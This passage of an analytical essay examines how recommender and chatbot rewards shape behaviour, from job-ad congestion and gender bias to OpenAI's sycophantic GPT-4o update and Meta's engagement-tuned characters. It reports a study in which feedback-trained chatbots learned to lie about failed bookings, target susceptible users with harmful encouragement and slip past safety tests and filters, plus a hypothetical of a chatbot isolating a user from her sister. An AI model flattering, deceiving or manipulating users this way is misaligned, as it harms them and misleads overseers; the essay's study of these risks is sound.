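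Le Barbanchon and colleagues also measured congestion. Users who saw no recommendations applied equally often to vacancies that could be recommended and those that couldn't, but were 1.5% less likely to end up working at the ones that could. Overall, recommending a job raised employment at that workplace by about 2%. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but they were less likely to succeed than the applications people would have made anyway, which reduced the effect by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

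For the last five months, the researchers also excluded half of the local job markets from recommendations and found no large displacement effects. That result is reassuring for recommenders that leave out the most popular vacancies, but a recommender that promoted them could cause much more congestion.

### Whether the system looks ahead

A delayed reward doesn't make a system far-sighted. InstaJob's reward may depend on what a recruiter does days after the notification, but it is still a reward for one notification about one job, and it doesn't depend on what the member will want next month.

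A system that maximised applications over a person's whole job search would instead gain from recommending jobs that she wants but probably won't get, provided she doesn't give up. If she applies for one job a week until she gets one, she will make ten applications on average when each has a 10% chance of success, and twenty when each has a 5% chance. The system could increase her applications in this way without changing her preferences.

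In *Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace*, Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues at LinkedIn (2025) propose a system that does plan ahead. It starts from an auction score with two parts: the employer's bid multiplied by the chance of a click, and the job's relevance to the seeker multiplied by a weight. A low weight brings in more money now but may drive seekers and employers away later. The system would use reinforcement learning to choose each person's weight to maximise the discounted sum of future "gains". The state consists of the current bids and relevance estimates, and the system would learn how the weight affects the next state.

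If LinkedIn trained such a system, both the training claim and the incentive claim could hold. The intended way to raise later gains is to show people better jobs so that they return. But if the weight also affected which jobs people found relevant, the system could gain by making them more interested in jobs with high bids. In the live test that Pourbabaee and colleagues report, relevance rose for the average and median seeker, and short-term revenue did not fall. But the test used weights from a simpler, static method, so it provides no evidence about planning.

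The description claim holds for all these systems, provided the analyst accounts for job seekers competing for the same vacancies. The training claim is weak for the systems known to have run. Liu et al. and Le Barbanchon et al. describe models fitted to past applications or clicks, and Shen et al. learn targeting rules by counting patterns in past hires. None of these methods rewards a recommendation for changing what a person later wants.

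### Why men and women see different jobs

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) examined how Facebook chooses who sees an advert within the audience that the advertiser selected. Even when advertisers chose a very inclusive audience, Facebook delivered some adverts unevenly across demographic groups. The advertiser's budget and the advert's content both contributed significantly. Budget can matter because advertisers compete for the same users. If others pay more to reach women, a low-budget job advert will mostly reach men, regardless of how likely either group is to click on it.

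An advert's content affects who sees it because Facebook predicts who will find it relevant. Suppose 3% of men and 2% of women would click on an advert for mechanics, and the employer can pay to show it to 1,000 people from an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Because of this small difference, a system that used only these group averages would show the advert to all the men and none of the women, for 30 clicks instead of the 25 from an even split. It would then collect no new data on women's clicks, so it couldn't detect whether more women had become interested. Real systems predict for individuals, so the gap would normally be less extreme.

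On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation, brought the case, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Their research found that Facebook showed receptionist adverts mainly to women and mechanic adverts mainly to men. NL Times quotes the Institute as explaining that the algorithm learns from users' clicks and can therefore promote stereotypes. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

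France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make sure its job adverts do not discriminate, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

The feedback loop in the Dutch explanation can't by itself explain a gap that appears as soon as an advert starts running. A new advert has no clicks of its own, so an immediate gap must come from competition between advertisers or from what the system learned from older adverts. If the gap then grows as clicks arrive, a loop is a likely cause. The reward matters in both cases, because rewarding a system for clicks favours acting on any difference in predicted interest. An auditor of a job board could separate these effects by creating new profiles that differ only in gender. Any difference in what the profiles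 are shown before they click on anything would come from the stated gender rather than from a loop in their own behaviour.

None of these explanations requires the system to have an incentive to change anyone. The Dutch ruling didn't require one either, because indirect discrimination covers apparently neutral practices that put a group at a disadvantage.

#### When the bias comes from recruiters

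A reward that depends on recruiters' responses can pass on their prejudices. In a hypothetical case, InstaJob's reward uses α = 0.2, and men and women each have a 50% chance of applying for a job. Recruiters respond to 20% of the men's applications but only 10% of the women's, purely out of prejudice. The expected reward is then 0.18 for a man and 0.14 for a woman. If the system notifies everyone whose expected reward is above 0.16, it notifies the men about the job but not the women.

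Yu and Saint-Jacques would not count this as algorithmic bias. They define a candidate's qualification by how likely she is to earn the reward, and test whether the algorithm scores equally qualified people differently. Here it does not, because its predictions are accurate. They argue that a measure used to assign fault to an algorithm should exclude bias that comes from its users. Their test is a reasonable way to find out whether the prediction model needs fixing, but the women still don't hear about the job. Reaching them would require changing the reward or the rule for sending notifications.

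*Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) describes how the company periodically retrained the ranking models in its recruiter search tool using recruiters' usage logs. Recruiters' past choices could therefore influence later rankings. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a step LinkedIn added to reorder candidates so that the results reflect the gender mix of the qualified pool. In a three-week test, more than 95% of searches met this standard, nearly three times as many as before, and LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all recruiters using the tool.

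### Changing what work people look for

A recommender can change which jobs people look for even when it gains nothing by doing so. In Sweden, a recommender suggested jobs that were further from users' stated occupations than the jobs they normally clicked on, and users clicked on the suggested jobs more once they saw them. Recommendations that broadened a person's search also did more to raise her chance of working at the recommended workplace, especially when the job was further from home. The system had only found patterns in clicks and had no goal of broadening anyone's search.

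The model of Bied and colleagues suggests another way this could happen. People apply for a job if it is better than continuing to search, so what they will accept depends on what else they expect to find. If a system keeps showing a trained accountant badly paid clerical jobs, she may conclude that nothing better is available and start applying for them, even if her tastes have not changed. Retraining would then treat her applications as evidence that she wants clerical work, and the system would show her more of it.

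To tell these apart, a job board could stop the recommendations for a random group and compare their typed searches with their earlier ones. The accountant might go back to searching for accountancy jobs once she sees the full range of vacancies. If she still searched for clerical work, the recommendations would have had a more lasting effect on what she looks for.

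## Applying the analysis to generated content and chatbots

In the decision process, a chatbot's action is its reply, which it writes rather than choosing from existing items as a feed does. The state is the conversation so far, anything the chatbot has stored about the user, and what she currently thinks. The reward is usually a score for the reply, which may include a prediction of whether she would press thumbs-up.

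A chatbot's possible actions are its possible replies, and there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible replies of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to list. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job to sell candles. A feed can encourage her only with existing articles and videos, while a chatbot can write praise for her plan that mentions her savings, her sister's doubts and the name she has chosen for the shop.

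The open set of actions also affects how developers train the model. They can't tell directly from a log of users' past responses which new reply would do best, because nobody has responded to it yet. After supervised learning, developers therefore usually tune the model with reinforcement learning on its own scored replies, much as Kuaishou tunes OneRec. This makes the training claim stronger for chatbots than for search engines, job boards or most feeds.

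### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

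For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply to the candle seller at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, and she would press thumbs-up with probability 0.3 for the frank reply and 0.6 for the flattering one. If thumbs-up is added with a weight of 0.4, the frank reply still wins, by 0.92 to 0.84. If a second change then adds as much to each score as thumbs-up did, the flattering reply wins by 1.08 to 1.04, although neither change would be enough alone.

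OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

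OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal. The signal probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The case supports the training claim but not the incentive claim. OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as rating responses to a prompt, so a flattering reply can be rewarded immediately because the user already likes praise. Training does not reward the model for making the user want more praise next month. The user may still come to want more, as in reallyeli's explanation of extreme content, but OpenAI's account contains no measurements of lasting changes in users.

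OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer horizon would have discouraged flattery if users tire of it, but rewarded it even more if they come to depend on it. OpenAI instead promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. These checks are separate from the reward, so they work however users respond, provided the testers notice the problem.

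### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot learns mainly from approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers updated the chatbot using the best- and worst-rated conversations as positive and negative examples. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

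| Situation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | 1 | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To lie that it worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
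| A user asks a political question | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers also found harmful behaviour in larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

In the first version of the therapy-like chats, every user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, whose background details implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

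The ratings from the other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because they came from conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that gave everyone the same reply would average 0.96 with good advice and −0.96 with encouragement, so it would give good advice. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can average 1 by giving each group the reply it prefers. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would see a small improvement.

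#### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the scores overstated how much safer the model had become. Even without this mixing, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

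They then used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced the harm but sometimes replaced an obvious fault with a subtle one. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other cases, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

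Some of the trained models wrote out reasoning that the user couldn't see before replying. They nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues are rightly cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

#### What simulated users can show

The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Real ratings are also sparser and noisier, and some people who like a reply at first will complain about it later.

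The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can find susceptible users and treat them differently, even when nobody designed it to. This result matters in practice only if a small minority of real users reward bad replies in some recognisable situation, which is a modest assumption. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made language models better at misleading real annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators are harder to target than users, because the model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its replies.

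Most of these results don't involve an incentive to change anyone. A one-turn chat has no later reward, so the chatbot gains only by satisfying a wish the user already has. But in the smoking scenario, the user starts out undecided, the first reply influences what she does, and what she does affects her later ratings. The chatbot therefore gains by changing her mind, which is user tampering on a small scale.

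Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. They attribute this to their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned a deployed chatbot for engagement. The product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It used data from conversations with each version to train the next.

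The main reward comes from a model of the preferences of trained annotators, who compare two replies and pick the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether a user would press thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes. Because these signals were noisy, Meta ended up using only those two predictions. It used them to choose replies for the training data, while the annotators' preferences guided the reinforcement learning.

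Choosing replies by predicting whether the user will answer extends the horizon by one message. A character who ends with "Shall I tell you what I found in the attic?" will probably get an answer, and so will one who misunderstands the user's question and has to be corrected. But the prediction doesn't account for whether the user comes back the next day.

Meta's A/B tests covered a longer period, seven days each. Seven of the eight launched versions beat the baseline on two measures of engagement, which Meta calls breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are far larger than the fractions of a percent that recommender teams celebrate, although a new product has more room for improvement. The gains don't necessarily come from a change in what users want. Over the same project, the share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59.2%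 to 84.8%, and a character that stays in role is more enjoyable to talk to. But a company that repeatedly builds on versions with higher weekly engagement can also select for versions that form habits within a week.

### Training over many turns

A chatbot can learn from long conversations without learning to plan over them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that trains on real conversations, using people's long-term histories and the feedback in their messages. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so if the model now gives the candle seller a different reply, the log still contains her answer to the old one. Training therefore can't credit the new reply with changing what she said next. The paper proposes that a deployed model should learn continually from its own conversations, which would let it train on people's responses to its new replies.

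*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does update after each exchange, by adjusting a numerical profile of the user. The system uses this profile to help choose which stored memories to include when the chatbot writes a reply. It then calculates a reward between −1 and 1 from words in the user's next message that express satisfaction or annoyance. If she changes the subject, the reward counts for less, because it is harder to tell whether she liked the reply. A positive reward moves her profile towards the memories that the chatbot used, and a negative one moves it away.

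Suppose the candle seller sounds pleased when the chatbot brings up her past successes and annoyed when it brings up her debts. The system will learn to retrieve the successes. This is personalised flattery with a horizon of one message, and it needs no change to the language model.

Simulated users could make training on longer interactions much cheaper. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a language model on records from a short-video platform to predict how a given user would respond to a given item. They then used its predicted ratings as the reward for a smaller model that recommends existing items. The simulator can add each predicted response to the user's history and then predict the next one. But in this training it predicts only one response to each of several items, all from the same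 history, so the recommender isn't rewarded for what the user does later. A developer could simulate many steps instead, and could train a chatbot by replacing the items with generated replies. The chatbot would then learn to exploit the simulator's errors about people as well as its accurate predictions.

Work on recommenders has gone further towards a retention reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* defines its ideal objective as a discounted sum of rewards for whether the user returns and stays active within a set time. It then replaces this objective with a proxy based on what the user does after engaging with a recommendation. The same ideal objective would work for a chatbot, with replies in place of recommended items. OpenAI and Meta instead describe rewards that are scores for individual replies.

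### Feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of short AI-generated videos. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) says that people can make and share videos and remix other people's, and that the feed will become more personalised over time. It doesn't say which signals determine the ranking. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* links to descriptions of the systems behind Facebook Reels, Instagram Explore and many other products, but not Vibes. The page is dated December 2023, before Vibes existed.

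OpenAI disclosed more about its Sora app. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the accounts a user follows and, unless the user has turned this off, their ChatGPT history. OpenAI said it might use these signals to predict whether a user would like a video and want to "riff off" it. Its stated aim was to favour creativity over passive scrolling. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so outsiders couldn't check whether a remix counted for more than a minute of watching. The app was no longer available as of 26 April 2026.

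In both products, people decide what to make and which videos to post. The feed then ranks the finished videos, much as TikTok's does. Calling the whole product a system that learns to generate whatever holds attention would require evidence that engagement with the feed trains the video generator, and these company documents don't provide it. Meta says on a help page that it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve them, but it doesn't say whether watching or liking a video in the feed counts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, the company's newer image generator draws on Instagram for social context. This adds information about the user to the generator's state, but it isn't evidence about the generator's reward.

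Engagement can still shape generated content by influencing the people who make it. If videos of talking cats get the most views, users will ask the generator for more talking cats. Remixing speeds this up because anyone can copy a popular video with a small change, and the feed then promotes the versions that do best. This process resembles population-based training, with videos in place of learners and users supplying the variation. It could produce very engaging videos even if the generator never learned anything from the feed.

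OpenAI's stated aim for Sora also shows that an incentive to change users can be deliberate and fairly harmless. A ranking system rewarded for participation over several months would earn more reward by turning people who only watch videos into people who make them, which is what OpenAI said it wanted.

### How long the episode lasts

The description claim holds for chatbots and for the Vibes and Sora video feeds. The training claim holds for OpenAI's and Meta's chatbots, by the companies' own accounts, but the documents on Vibes and Sora don't establish it for either the ranking or the generator. Whether the incentive claim holds depends on which later events count towards the reward for a reply.

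| Rewards counted | How a reply can raise them |
|---|---|
| Approval of this reply | By appealing to tastes the user already has |
| Whether she sends another message | Also by leaving something unfinished |
| Ratings for the rest of the conversation | Also by changing her mood, or what she decides to do |
| Use over the following months | Also by changing her habits, her beliefs or whom she turns to for advice |

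A long reply doesn't lengthen the horizon, just as OneRec's tokens don't, because the user responds only once the reply is finished. Memory doesn't lengthen it either. It lets the chatbot tailor its flattery, but the chatbot isn't rewarded for the user's visits next month unless training counts them. Training over a longer horizon also requires a real or simulated user who can answer each new reply, which a log of old conversations doesn't provide.

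Suppose the chatbot could tell the candle seller that her sister doesn't really understand her. She dislikes hearing this, so the chatbot gets less approval today. But there is a 5% chance that she will start bringing her problems to the chatbot instead, and the gain in each later conversation would then equal today's loss. This is the same calculation as for the man and topic X, with each conversation as one step. The remark raises the total reward only if training adds up rewards over more than 21 conversations. If training rewarded each reply separately, it would discourage the remark, while flattery about the candles would raise the reward immediately.
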